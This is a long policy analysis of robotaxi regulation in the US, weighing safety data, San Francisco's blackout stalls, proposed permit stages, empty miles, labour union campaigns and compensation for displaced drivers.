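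Regulation can raise fares too. The Washington bill would have taxed robotaxis 15 cents a mile, while the city's petrol tax is about 1.4 cents a mile. The Innovation Majority Institute, another group that favours robotaxis, argued that the fee would deter the price-conscious residents who had most to gain. Farrah's association values the crashes that Waymo avoided in San Francisco at $71 million over 29.88 million miles, or about $2.40 a mile. If that industry estimate is roughly right, the tax would discourage trips whose safety benefit to the city is worth far more than the revenue.

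Limits on fleet size can lengthen waiting times. The Institute for Progress expected average waits in Washington of more than 30 minutes with 200 cars per company, and about 15 minutes with 600 cars from each of two companies. A small fleet spread across a whole city may also drive more empty miles to reach each passenger, so a cap meant to limit traffic could partly defeat its purpose.

### The charge that incumbents are protecting themselves

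In *Trial Lawyers and Labor Unions Scheming To Thwart the Driverless Vehicle Revolution*, the economist de Rugy (2026) blames lawyers, who earn fees from crash claims, and unions, which represent people who drive for a living, for delaying autonomous vehicles. On this view, both groups have money at stake and can use safety as a respectable argument for keeping out a competitor.

Some evidence suggests that established interests influence the rules. Labour groups opposed the bills that stalled in at least eight states in 2026. In Washington, the revised bill tied robotaxi permits to a right for rideshare drivers to organise, which does not directly affect how safely a robotaxi drives. The mileage tax would have applied only to automated cars, although a human-driven Uber takes up the same road space.

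These examples show that opponents have interests to protect, but they are weak evidence that safety was a pretext, because the provisions were openly about work and revenue. Some advocates of caution also do not compete with robotaxis. Washington's cyclists would benefit from fewer crashes, yet their association praised the bill's cautious approach. Even a rival's warning can be correct, so a safety rule should be judged by whether it reduces a real risk at a reasonable cost.

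The Foundation for American Innovation proposed that if the US Department of Transportation missed its deadline of 60 days for a testing process or 180 days for a commercial one, whatever the reason for the delay, the law would presume the activity legal, subject to the law's other requirements. Officials could no longer block a service by doing nothing, but they could still impose safety conditions.

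Robotaxi companies also support rules that keep out competitors. Peña endorsed a federal ban on Chinese automated driving software, saying it would protect critical infrastructure. In the same testimony, he said Chinese companies operate the world's largest fleets after Waymo's.

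## The case for caution and local control

Those who want slower deployment include safety engineers, fire and transport departments, city councils, and groups that campaign for walking and public transport. Few ask for a permanent ban. Most want companies to meet conditions before they add cars, and want cities to help set those conditions. In his Senate testimony, Smith answered the argument that delay causes deaths. He said people are dying because "we are careless about road safety generally", and not because anyone is careful about automation. He added that he could not yet hail a robotaxi in Toronto, Sydney or London, but he could cross the street. This is a good reply to anyone who blames regulators for most road deaths, but it does not show that holding robotaxis back does no harm, since a city could make its streets safer and admit the cars as well.

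### What an average crash rate can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, disputes the idea that a robotaxi need only be safer than the average driver. A fleet can crash less often than human drivers and still shift risk from one group to another, such as from passengers to pedestrians. It can also repeat a dangerous error, such as driving past stopped school buses, that a good overall record hides. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that NHTSA already looks for a defect or a pattern of harm, and has not traditionally weighed it against the vehicle's overall safety.

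Autonomous vehicles can cause harm without crashing. A car that stops in the road because its software is uncertain may avoid a collision but block a fire engine, and crash statistics don't record that delay. NHTSA (2026), which otherwise promotes the technology, told developers on 8 July 2026 that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

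Larger fleets encounter rarer problems. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects new ones with every tenfold increase in a fleet. If each car drives 150 miles a day, a fault that occurs once in 10 million miles would appear about once in two years in a fleet of 100 cars, every 17 days in a fleet of 4,000, and more than once a day in a fleet of 100,000. Growth alone does not make the cars more dangerous, because the fault is no more likely on any given mile, but a small fleet's clean record is very weak evidence about whether such a fault exists.

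Waymo (2026) responds with its overall record, estimating that its fleet has one fewer serious-injury crash every eight days than human drivers would over the same distance. A reader who commented on Koopman's post objected that he counts every disruptive act by a robotaxi but treats the human drivers it replaces as neutral, although they cause trouble too and some rideshare drivers assault passengers. The objection is fair, and settling it would require counting how often human drivers obstruct ambulances, much as researchers already count their crashes. Koopman expects society to judge robotaxis incident by incident anyway. He may be right about the politics, but a regulator cannot use that prediction to determine whether a given restriction would save lives.

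### When one fault stops many cars

Robotaxis from one company run the same software and rely on the same remote staff, so a single problem with either can stop many of them at once, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately.

San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025 is the critics' main example. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m. requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at the junctions. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The trouble arose because so many cars sent requests at once, and any one of them could probably have crossed any of those junctions on an ordinary day.

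The company's emergency hotline had the same weakness. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The agency concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. Its main worry is an earthquake happening when a much larger fleet is on the streets.

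Waymo replied that over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had ordinary causes such as congestion. It has since added alerts for a surge in requests and a way to mark a blackout area. Its cars no longer need to send requests about dark traffic lights in a regional outage, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Because the cars share software, one correction reaches all of them faster than anyone could retrain a city's human drivers.

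The correction deals with the last emergency, but the city also wants plans for future ones. SFMTA asked the commission to require companies to have emergency plans that expand with their fleets, to consult local agencies on those plans, and to test them in joint exercises. Waymo saw no need for new rules. The commission had not taken up the request by September 2026. Baker's proposal that month dealt only with administrative matters and left the proceeding open.

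### Who can see the evidence

Outsiders see only a small part of what companies record about their cars, which is almost everything the cars do. *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the city's transport planning agency, describes the gaps. NHTSA collected reports of crashes but not of miles driven or blocked emergency vehicles. The Public Utilities Commission received more, but companies claimed confidentiality for much of it, and the commission had listed some of those claims as "under review" for over three years.

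California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since widened its reporting rules, which partly addresses the complaint, but the reports do not help a city that cannot read them. Waymo released its blackout figures voluntarily and said that this did not waive its claims over similar data. San Francisco learned the number of stops from that release, but still did not know where they happened or how long they lasted.

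The length and location of the stops may matter more than their number. Between July and September 2026, Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help about 1,760 times a day, across a fleet of more than 2,000. If the two counts use similar definitions, 1,593 stops among 829 cars is roughly twice the usual daily rate per car, which hardly explains the chaos people saw. A half-hour stop in front of an ambulance is far worse than a two-minute stop in a side street, but each counts as one stop in the total.

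Waymo also says that nobody can interpret a stop without expert review. That supports reviewing the stops with the city, as SFMTA proposed, more than it supports withholding records of them. Companies have a stronger claim to secrecy over trip records, which could show competitors where demand is, than over records of cars stopped on a public road.

Observers friendlier to the industry also want better data. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, but still calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system. Senator Markey (2026) called the industry "deeply opaque" about its remote staff and asked NHTSA to investigate.

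### Empty miles, kerbs and buses

The objection that robotaxis take up street space does not depend on whether they crash. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed 86 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California up to December 2025 and found a passenger on board for about 54 percent of them. Waymo says its empty driving is falling, and empty miles per trip did fall from 5.1 to 2.8 in a little over two years. But empty miles as a share of all driving have hardly changed since mid-2025, when they levelled off at 43 to 45 percent.

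In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans used Californian data to estimate how robotaxis would affect traffic in New York. They found that a Waymo drives 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for Uber and Lyft cars in New York, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026), which shares a parent company with Open Plans. A Waymo therefore drives about 15 percent more in total per passenger mile. The researchers expected 2,000 robotaxis to drive 293,800 miles a day, all of which would be extra traffic if no other car left the road. If the robotaxis only replaced Uber and Lyft trips, they would add about 38,000 miles a day, based on the same figures.

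The comparison is between California and New York, where a driver probably finds the next passenger sooner. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that ordinary ridesharing vehicles drive empty over 40 percent of the time, which is close to Waymo's share. Less parking could increase empty driving in New York, though. Californian robotaxis spend 58 percent of their empty time parked, and the Hunter College team estimated that cutting this to 25 percent would add roughly 62,000 miles a day. A city can give empty robotaxis kerb space or let them circle, and Waymo would like the kerb space. The company also notes that New York has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers, so a few thousand robotaxis would be a small part of the trade.

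Empty miles offset only part of the safety benefit of robotaxis, though the transport writer David Zipper, quoted in Streetsblog California (2026), says they "seem to counteract the safety claims" of the companies. The net saving in the Washington example was (*r* − 0.2)*h*, where *r* is the share of robotaxi miles that replace human driving. On the New York figures, *r* is about 0.87 if each trip replaces an Uber ride and 0.58 if it replaces a drive in the passenger's own car. Compared with the ideal case, in which every robotaxi mile replaces human driving, robotaxis would prevent about a sixth fewer deaths if they replaced Uber rides and about half as many if they replaced private cars.

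If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, *r* is zero and the trip adds risk. Koopman and Widen stress that public transport is far safer than driving, and that losing passengers can undermine funding for the service the remaining passengers use. The evidence for this comes mostly from earlier ride-hailing apps. SFCTA cites research that attributed half of the growth in San Francisco's congestion between 2010 and 2016 to Uber and Lyft, which had up to 6,000 cars on the city's streets at a time. Waymo had just over 1,200 in the whole Bay Area in September 2026.

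Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, support robotaxis with reservations and consider a tax on miles driven and a congestion charge. They want to avoid rules that distort the choice between modes of travel. A charge on robotaxis alone, for example, could send people back to private cars, which take up as much road space. They also see an opportunity, because a few fleet owners are easier to regulate than millions of motorists, at least until the industry becomes large enough to resist.

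### Permits that a company has to earn

San Francisco's transportation authority designed a permit system to address these concerns, with advice from Koopman and Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University. A company would move through five stages and could drop back a stage if its performance slipped. Limits on fleet size, streets and hours would be tightest when the cars first ran without a safety driver, and would then loosen in steps.

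| Stage | Cars per company for every 250,000 residents | Where and when | Minimum miles | Blocked emergency responses allowed per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 100 | nearly anywhere, at any hour | none | 0 |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 50 | quieter areas in the evening, up to 25 mph | 2 million with a safety driver | 70 |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | as in the pilot | 1 million driverless | 30 |
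| Commercial 2 | 500 | outside the urban core, midday and evening, up to 35 mph | 2 million driverless | 4 |
| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | nearly anywhere, at any hour | 5 million driverless | 2 |

The last cap is generous. It would let one company run about 3,300 cars in San Francisco, a city of about 830,000 people. The mileage requirements are much stricter than those in California, which since April 2026 has required 50,000 miles at each testing stage. SFCTA (2025) had urged the state to require at least a million, and noted that serious defects can remain even after millions of miles, as they did at Cruise, which lost its permits in 2023.

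The proposed limits on harm need more work. One allows 75 injuries per 100 million miles, the national average. Waymo's own benchmark for human drivers on its streets is 377 injury crashes over that distance. A company with Waymo's record, 82 percent below that benchmark, would have about 68 and barely pass, while an ordinary San Francisco driver would fail badly. The limit on deaths is too easy to meet, because a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would probably kill nobody in 5 million miles. SFCTA calls the figures placeholders, leaves the final decision to the regulator's judgement, and says the stages are meant to limit the public's exposure to risk rather than to prove that a car is safe.

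The limit on stops would affect Waymo most. At the last stage, it allows 125 stops per million miles, counting only stops that last more than two minutes and hold up a traffic lane. Even if only a tenth of the stops for remote help in California between July and September 2026 counted, Waymo would have needed to drive about 130 million miles to stay within the limit, roughly twice what its national fleet drives in three months. The authority had to test its system on invented data because the real figures were not available.

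Supporters of faster deployment object that small fleets mean long waits and more empty driving. The objection also applies to San Francisco's early stages, but a cap that rises with good performance at least lets a company reduce both problems by earning a larger fleet.

### Tickets and duties towards emergency crews

Koopman also asks whether a company is held responsible for a driving offence as a person would be, and whether it pays the police when an officer has to move its car. When he wrote, police in California could not give a robotaxi a real ticket. California's new notices of noncompliance and penalties for obstruction are steps towards what he wanted, although neither requires companies to pay cities for officers' time.

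Fire crews want a signal on the outside of the car to show that it is driving itself and whether it will stay put, so that they can work around it safely. The state's revised draft rules kept an indicator inside the cabin but dropped the outside one after industry objections, according to SFMTA. Waymo points to its incident team, which works around the clock and includes staff with public safety experience.

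### How much power cities should have

"Unfortunately, the city cannot regulate Waymo," Supervisor Bilal Mahmood told a San Francisco hearing on the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reported. His complaint is about accountability, because city staff move the stranded cars and residents complain to city hall, but the state has the power to set conditions. In its 2023–24 session, the California Legislature considered a bill to give large cities authority over driverless services, but they still had no such authority in 2026.

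Some city leaders want less than a veto over robotaxis. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has helped Waymo expand, but after the blackout he asked for "a direct line of communication", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). In July 2026 he asked the state to set standards for robotaxis during major events and emergencies, according to a press release from Witherite Law Group (2026), a firm that represents injured people.

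The industry's main reply is that differing rules are costly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Tesla's Lars Moravy, like Waymo's Peña, made this point to senators about state rules, and city rules would add many more differences. It would be impractical for a robotaxi to follow a new speed cap or closing hour in each city between San Francisco and San José. The objection is much weaker against a shared emergency plan or a duty to disclose where cars get stuck, because neither changes how a car drives.

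Carmakers prefer national standards. The National Association of Consumer Advocates (2026) objects that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would override local rules without setting any federal safety standard in their place. Under the draft that Smart Cities Dive (2026) described in January, companies would write and certify their own safety cases.

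## The labour case, and the evidence on jobs

Better software and emergency plans would meet many of the cities' objections, but drivers mainly object to the threat to their incomes. A robotaxi that never crashed would increase that threat, because more passengers would choose it over a flawed one. Labour groups have therefore sought rules on work as well as safety, and by July 2026 they were "successfully beating back legislative efforts in many states", according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026).

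### Who stands to lose

The Teamsters organise truck and delivery drivers, whose jobs are at risk from trucks that use the same kind of software as robotaxis, though not from robotaxis themselves. The Transport Workers Union represents bus and subway staff. Cheap robotaxis could take passengers from buses and subways, and driverless buses might later threaten bus drivers' jobs.

The New York Taxi Workers Alliance represents taxi and app drivers. Some of them own a medallion, the city licence that allows a yellow cab to pick up passengers on the street. Owners borrowed heavily to buy medallions, which once sold for as much as a million dollars, before Uber and Lyft cut their value. An owner who now lost passengers to autonomous vehicles would lose income and part of the value of the medallion that secures the loan. App drivers have no medallion, but many owe money on a car they bought for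 the work.

Rideshare drivers have only recently won unions. The App Drivers Union, which Massachusetts certified in May 2026, represents more than 70,000 people (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). It began negotiating a first contract with Uber and Lyft in August, and its leaders complain that the companies lack urgency (Adame, 2026, *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages*). *Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Rally for First-Ever Union Contract* (Marinelli, 2026) describes Latino drivers as central to the campaign. Immigrants often do this work because it has few entry requirements, so losing it can hurt them more than it would hurt drivers with other options.

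Michele Dottin, who has driven for apps in New York for 11 years, told News 12 (2026) that few other jobs let an independent contractor "still maintain a decent livelihood". Raynor, a Washington driver, told Velazquez (2026) that if robotaxis take some of the demand, drivers in the apps' lower tiers could lose most of their rides while those at the top notice little. The apps rank drivers by how consistently they work and offer rides to the top tiers first.

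Drivers also object to who receives the fare. A human driver splits it with the app and usually spends their share locally, while a robotaxi's fare goes to the companies that own and dispatch it. Fortune (2023) reported that Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, accused officials of "trading our safety and jobs for increased corporate profits". Action Network's petition *Stop Waymo’s Autonomous Vehicles from Spreading in New Jersey* adds that companies need not ask the communities where they operate for consent.

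### What labour groups ask for

The most restrictive demand is for a safety driver in every vehicle. A New Jersey bill would require one throughout a three-year pilot, according to New Jersey 101.5.

Fleet caps allow autonomous cars but limit how much work they can take from drivers. The Washington bill would have capped each company at 200 cars until 2028. After that, a company could have asked for more by submitting a plan for parking, driving without passengers and serving all parts of the city.

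A tax or fee can raise money for drivers who lose work. The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would combine the mileage tax with $6 million in fees for each company's first three-year permit. After administrative costs, half of the revenue would go to public transport and half to training for drivers who had lost work or might lose it, according to the law firm Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) reports that the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union wants 50 cents to $1 per ride for a "driver transition fund" that would pay for grants as well as training.

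The right to unionise does not limit robotaxis directly. American labour law mostly provides for bargaining with one employer at a time, and it excludes independent contractors. The new state schemes let drivers bargain across the whole rideshare sector while remaining contractors. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) leaves open whether unions can organise drivers on those terms. Robotaxis make organising harder, because a strike does less harm to a company that can send driverless cars instead. A good contract for drivers might even speed up automation. Uber warns that robotaxi companies may favour cities where human drivers cost more, since replacing them there saves more money.

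Labour groups also want officials to study the effect on jobs before they approve a service. Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School, whom Wilkins quotes, says policymakers struggle to choose a direction until they know the total effect on society. But officials can use a study to delay approval. A 2020 law in Washington, D.C., required a report on deployment within two years, and the city's transport department delivered it in April 2026, three and a half years late, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. If approval had depended on that report, the department could have kept robotaxis out by not finishing it.

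### California's human-operator bills

Labour's best-known attempt to require safety drivers by law was California's Assembly Bill 316, which the legislature passed in September 2023. The Teamsters sponsored the bill, and highway safety advocates backed it. It would have required a human driver in any automated vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds, from large delivery vans to articulated lorries. It also told the Department of Motor Vehicles to report on safety and employment, with a deadline of 2029 or later, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. In practice, the driver requirement would have lasted at least five years.

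The campaign made arguments about both safety and jobs. The Teamsters drove a convoy of lorries from Los Angeles to the state capitol and warned that if Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign the bill, the union would "never let him forget it", 404 Media reported. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, compared a driverless lorry to an aeroplane without a pilot. Technology companies and chambers of commerce opposed the bill.

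Newsom vetoed the bill on 22 September, calling it "not needed at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). He also told the state's labour agency to recommend ways to soften any job losses, Carrier Management (2023) reported.

State rules required a safety driver in heavy vehicles both before and after the veto, as FreightWaves' *Governor vetoes autonomous trucking ban in California* points out, so the veto did not put driverless lorries on the road. The dispute was about who could lift that requirement. Under the bill, lifting it would have taken another act of the legislature, where unions are strong, whereas the veto left the Department of Motor Vehicles able to do it by changing its regulations.

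Legislators passed a nearly identical measure, Assembly Bill 2286, in 2024. It explicitly mentioned carrying passengers as well as goods, and its jobs report would have come in 2030 at the earliest. Newsom vetoed it too. In his veto message, reproduced in CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), he noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorised tests of heavy automated vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He also wrote that the bill's supporters had not accepted several rounds of amendments suggested by his office.

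The department's April 2026 revision then opened the way for driverless lorries, although the unions had won two votes in the legislature. Neither bill would have affected Waymo's cars, which weigh far less than 10,000 pounds. Later campaigns could still copy the bills by seeking a rule that sounds like a safety precaution and keeps a worker in the vehicle until officials have studied the effects on jobs.

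### Why a safety driver removes the business case

Waymo's 4,000 cars provide about 500,000 paid rides a week, or 18 rides per car per day. If a car works 16 hours a day and a safety driver costs $25 an hour, including payroll taxes, the driver costs $400 a day, or about $22 a ride. The median price of an ordinary rideshare trip in San Francisco is $16.95, according to *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, a report by Gridwise, which collects data from gig drivers. The driver would therefore cost more than a competitor's ride, and the company would still have to pay for the car, its sensors, its electricity and its remote staff.

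An ordinary rideshare driver is cheaper for the app than a robotaxi with a safety driver, because the rideshare driver supplies the car and earns nothing between rides. A robotaxi with a safety driver has the costs of both driverless and human-driven services, and it cannot reach the low prices the industry needs to grow. S&P Global estimates that robotaxis probably need to charge about $1 a mile to be profitable at scale, compared with $3.25 for human drivers, according to a Gridwise press release (2026).

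A company might still pay safety drivers for a while to gather data or establish itself in a city, as Waymo does during tests. But it would have little reason to run a large fleet that way. A safety-driver rule therefore protects jobs mainly by keeping the service small, and creates few jobs inside the cars.

### How many people drive, and for how long

The number of people working in American taxi and rideshare services rose from about 200,000 in 2013 to more than 1.2 million in 2019, according to NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*. Massachusetts has 70,000 app drivers, and New York has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers.

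Most ride-hailing drivers work part-time. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Lyft found in 2024 that 88 percent of its drivers drove fewer than 20 hours a week on its app and that 91 percent also had another job or were studying. Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) reports that 61 percent of the company's drivers and couriers worldwide use the app for fewer than 20 hours a week, and 85 percent for fewer than 40.

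These figures make driving look more casual than it is. A person who drives 18 hours a week for Uber and 18 for Lyft counts as part-time on both apps. The busiest drivers also do a disproportionate share of the work. If Uber's three groups average 10, 30 and 50 hours a week, the 15 percent in the top group do more than a third of all the driving. Advocates of robotaxis are right that most drivers would not lose their main income, but the drivers who would lose it do a large minority of the work.

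### What has happened to pay where robotaxis run

Gridwise has compared human drivers' pay in cities with robotaxis to human drivers' pay nationwide. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* gives the July figures, and its *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* gives the hourly figures for late 2025. The platform fee is the share of the rider's payment that Uber or Lyft keeps.

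| Area | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, year to the last quarter of 2025 | Platform fee rate, spring 2024 to spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | no fall | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | not included | no fall | −28.7% |
| United States | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% (outside these cities) |

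In late 2025, drivers in the five cities completed 5.3 percent fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, while the national figure fell by 2.6 percent. The drop in Los Angeles was almost 10 percent. These declines are consistent with robotaxis taking passengers, which would make drivers wait longer between rides. Uber, which has its own data, also says that its drivers' hourly earnings fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2025.

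The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Gridwise compares markets and says it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes. Drivers' pay in a city may also fall because more people have signed up to drive. In every city with figures for both dates, the decline was smaller in late 2025 than in July, although Waymo was growing.

The newest data show better results for drivers. Between spring 2024 and spring 2026, San Francisco's median platform fee dropped from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip while the rider's price stayed the same, and drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter. One explanation is that Uber and Lyft took a smaller share to keep drivers and compete with Waymo, and so bore some of the cost of competition themselves, at least for a time.

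Quarterly earnings can also rise because people drive longer hours to make up for lower hourly pay, or because the lowest earners quit, which raises the average among those who remain. Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) found in *Driving the Gig Economy* that low-earning taxi drivers became more likely to leave the trade when Uber arrived, while high earners mostly stayed.

That study also found that taxi drivers lost earnings in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, but lost less, or nothing, in more heavily regulated markets. Unions can fairly cite this as evidence that regulation reduces the harm new competition does to drivers. It is weaker evidence for capping robotaxis, because the limits applied to existing taxis, not to Uber. Uber also created many driving jobs while it hurt existing drivers, and robotaxis will not create such jobs.

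Uber says drivers' earnings have held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where passengers can get a robotaxi through its app. The late-2025 figures largely support this, although Atlanta's union says its members report lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo arrived in June 2025. Uber attributes the steady earnings to its mix of drivers and robotaxis, but small fleets may explain them just as well, since Waymo has far fewer cars in Austin and Atlanta than in the Bay Area or Los Angeles.

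### Forecasts of displacement

The most quoted forecast starts from Uber's estimate that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers. Waymo's cars average 125 rides a week, or about 31 for each of those four drivers. At two trips an hour, each driver would work about 16 hours a week, so one car would do the work of about 1.6 full-time drivers. On that basis, Waymo's 4,000 cars do the work of about 16,000 part-time drivers, or just over 6,000 full-time ones.

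A robotaxi that does the work of several drivers does not necessarily displace that many. Some of its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home, so their rides take no work from rideshare drivers. Uber's policy chief, Javi Correoso, told a council meeting in Washington that one driverless car displaces roughly four drivers, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. That would be true only if every robotaxi ride replaced a rideshare trip with a human driver.

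If each robotaxi did the work of four drivers, replacing every app driver would take 17,500 robotaxis in Massachusetts and at least 25,000 in New York. Waymo hoped to have 20,000 nationwide by the end of 2027, so robotaxis would not soon replace every driver in either place, even if the law allowed it. S&P Global expects human drivers to provide most American rides until about 2041. Forecasts that far ahead depend heavily on price, and in November 2025 a robotaxi ride in San Francisco still cost more than an ordinary rideshare trip.

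Drivers could suffer long before that date, because a moderate fall in demand is enough to lengthen their waits between rides and cut their hourly pay. Their losses also depend on how an app assigns rides. UCLA Anderson Review describes a modelling study in which adding robotaxis to a fleet need not harm drivers, and could even help them, under some dispatch policies. The study shows only that this is possible, and ride-hailing companies have no obligation to choose such a policy.

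Gonzalez Fletcher's estimate for lorries was far larger, at a quarter of a million jobs in California. She was describing what would happen if companies removed the drivers and gave no date, so the figure is better read as the number of jobs at risk than as a forecast of losses.

### The jobs robotaxis create

Autonomous taxis still need people to do the parts of a driver's job that are not driving. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), the doctoral researcher Leah Kaplan lists remote operators, customer support, fleet maintenance and incident coordination. People also have to clean and charge the cars.

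A company would need about 1.6 full-time employees per car to replace the lost driving work. That seems unlikely, since a service with that many staff would save little by removing the driver. Uber agrees that the new positions are "unlikely to absorb the majority of affected drivers". These jobs also suit different people, because depot shifts lack the flexibility that attracts students and parents to app-based driving, and remote staff need not live in the city where the cars run.

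Other trades could also lose jobs. In its report, the Washington transport department expects less need for parking enforcement, insurance adjusters, repair technicians, trauma care and injury lawyers, according to WTOP's *As DC weighs robotaxis* (2026). Most of these losses would result directly from fewer crashes, so they are a poor reason to keep the cars out, though a city would still need to plan for them.

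### Uber's alliance with labour

After years of fighting drivers' organisations, Uber began in 2026 to make some of their arguments to legislators. It wants any robotaxi company to run a "hybrid network", with human drivers and driverless cars on the same app. According to a Financial Times report summarised in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), Uber's lobbyists in New Jersey proposed that people drive at least 85 percent of rides during a three-year pilot.

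The proposal would suit Uber well. A company that gave 15,000 robotaxi rides a week would have to provide another 85,000 with human drivers. Uber already has those drivers, while Waymo would have to recruit them or offer its cars through an app that has them, as it does through Uber in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo says the rule is unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services in several cities. Rogers, whose think tank favours robotaxis, called Uber's plan an attempt at "regulatory capture".

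Uber also has more than $10 billion in robotaxis, through vehicle purchases and stakes in companies that develop them. Its director of autonomous vehicle policy, Harry Hartfield, told Axios that the industry would not succeed in places like Chicago, Boston or New York without engaging on the difficult issues (*Exclusive: Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push*, 2026). Uber concedes that robotaxis could mean less work for many of its drivers over the long run, and argues for a slower transition.

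Manny Pastreich is president of 32BJ SEIU, the New York-based service workers' union allied with Uber. He told the Financial Times that Uber and labour had occasionally been on the same side and that their pressure had helped delay robotaxis, but that the union was not counting on Uber's support to last. A former Uber executive told the paper, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose." The alliance makes sense for both while Waymo is the main threat, but it would come under strain once Uber had enough robotaxis of its own to want the 85 percent rule lifted.

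### Whether compensation would serve drivers better

When a technology benefits many people and harms a few, economists usually recommend allowing it and compensating those it harms. A ban helps current drivers only while it lasts, gives them no money to find other work, and denies passengers the service. The Institute for Progress therefore supported help for displaced drivers in Washington, but wanted cash instead of training.

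The evidence on training supports that preference. One analysis of US Department of Labor programmes found that retraining had a slightly negative but statistically insignificant effect on earnings. A review of 40 programmes abroad found that they raised employment by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. The Foundation for American Innovation, which cites both, adds that officials judge such programmes by whether people find full-time work, which most part-time drivers are not looking for.

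The hardest problem with cash compensation is deciding who qualifies. App drivers rarely lose their jobs on a particular day. Rides become scarcer, and they eventually stop logging in. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that a fund could not identify displaced workers, and proposes giving all the money to public transport. The Institute for Progress suggests a workable test, which is to pay people who earned most of their income from rideshare driving before robotaxis arrived. Because the test uses past income, it would not encourage people to start driving in order to claim. Officials could check that income from tax records and the apps' data without asking why anyone stopped driving. The test should also spare drivers the long waits and complicated rules that weakened Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports.

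The sums on offer were small, though. In Washington, four companies with 200 cars each would pay about $6.6 million a year in mileage tax if each car drove 150 miles a day. Permit fees would add $8 million a year at first. The fund's half of the total would be $7.3 million before administrative costs. On Uber's ratio, the 800 cars would do the work of 3,200 drivers, so the fund would have about $2,300 a year per driver, falling to about $1,300 once the companies moved to cheaper renewal permits. On the same basis, Atlanta's proposed fee would raise between $800 and $1,600 a year per driver if 200 cars operated there.

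A full-time driver who grosses $50,000 a year and loses 5 percent of it is $2,500 worse off. Payments of this size could roughly cover a fall like the one Gridwise measured in 2025, but they would be far too small to replace a driver's whole income. Restricting them to people who had depended on driving would make each payment larger. Medallion owners would still need a different form of compensation, because their losses include the value of the licence.

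Larger payments should be affordable in principle. At the industry's estimate of $2.40 per mile in avoided crash costs, the 800 cars would save about $105 million a year, or $33,000 for each of the 3,200 drivers. But most of that benefit goes to insurers, hospitals and people who avoid being hurt, not to the robotaxi company, and a tax high enough to collect it from the company would stop the service. A city that wanted to compensate drivers fully would probably have to use general taxation, which spreads the cost among everyone who gains from safer streets.

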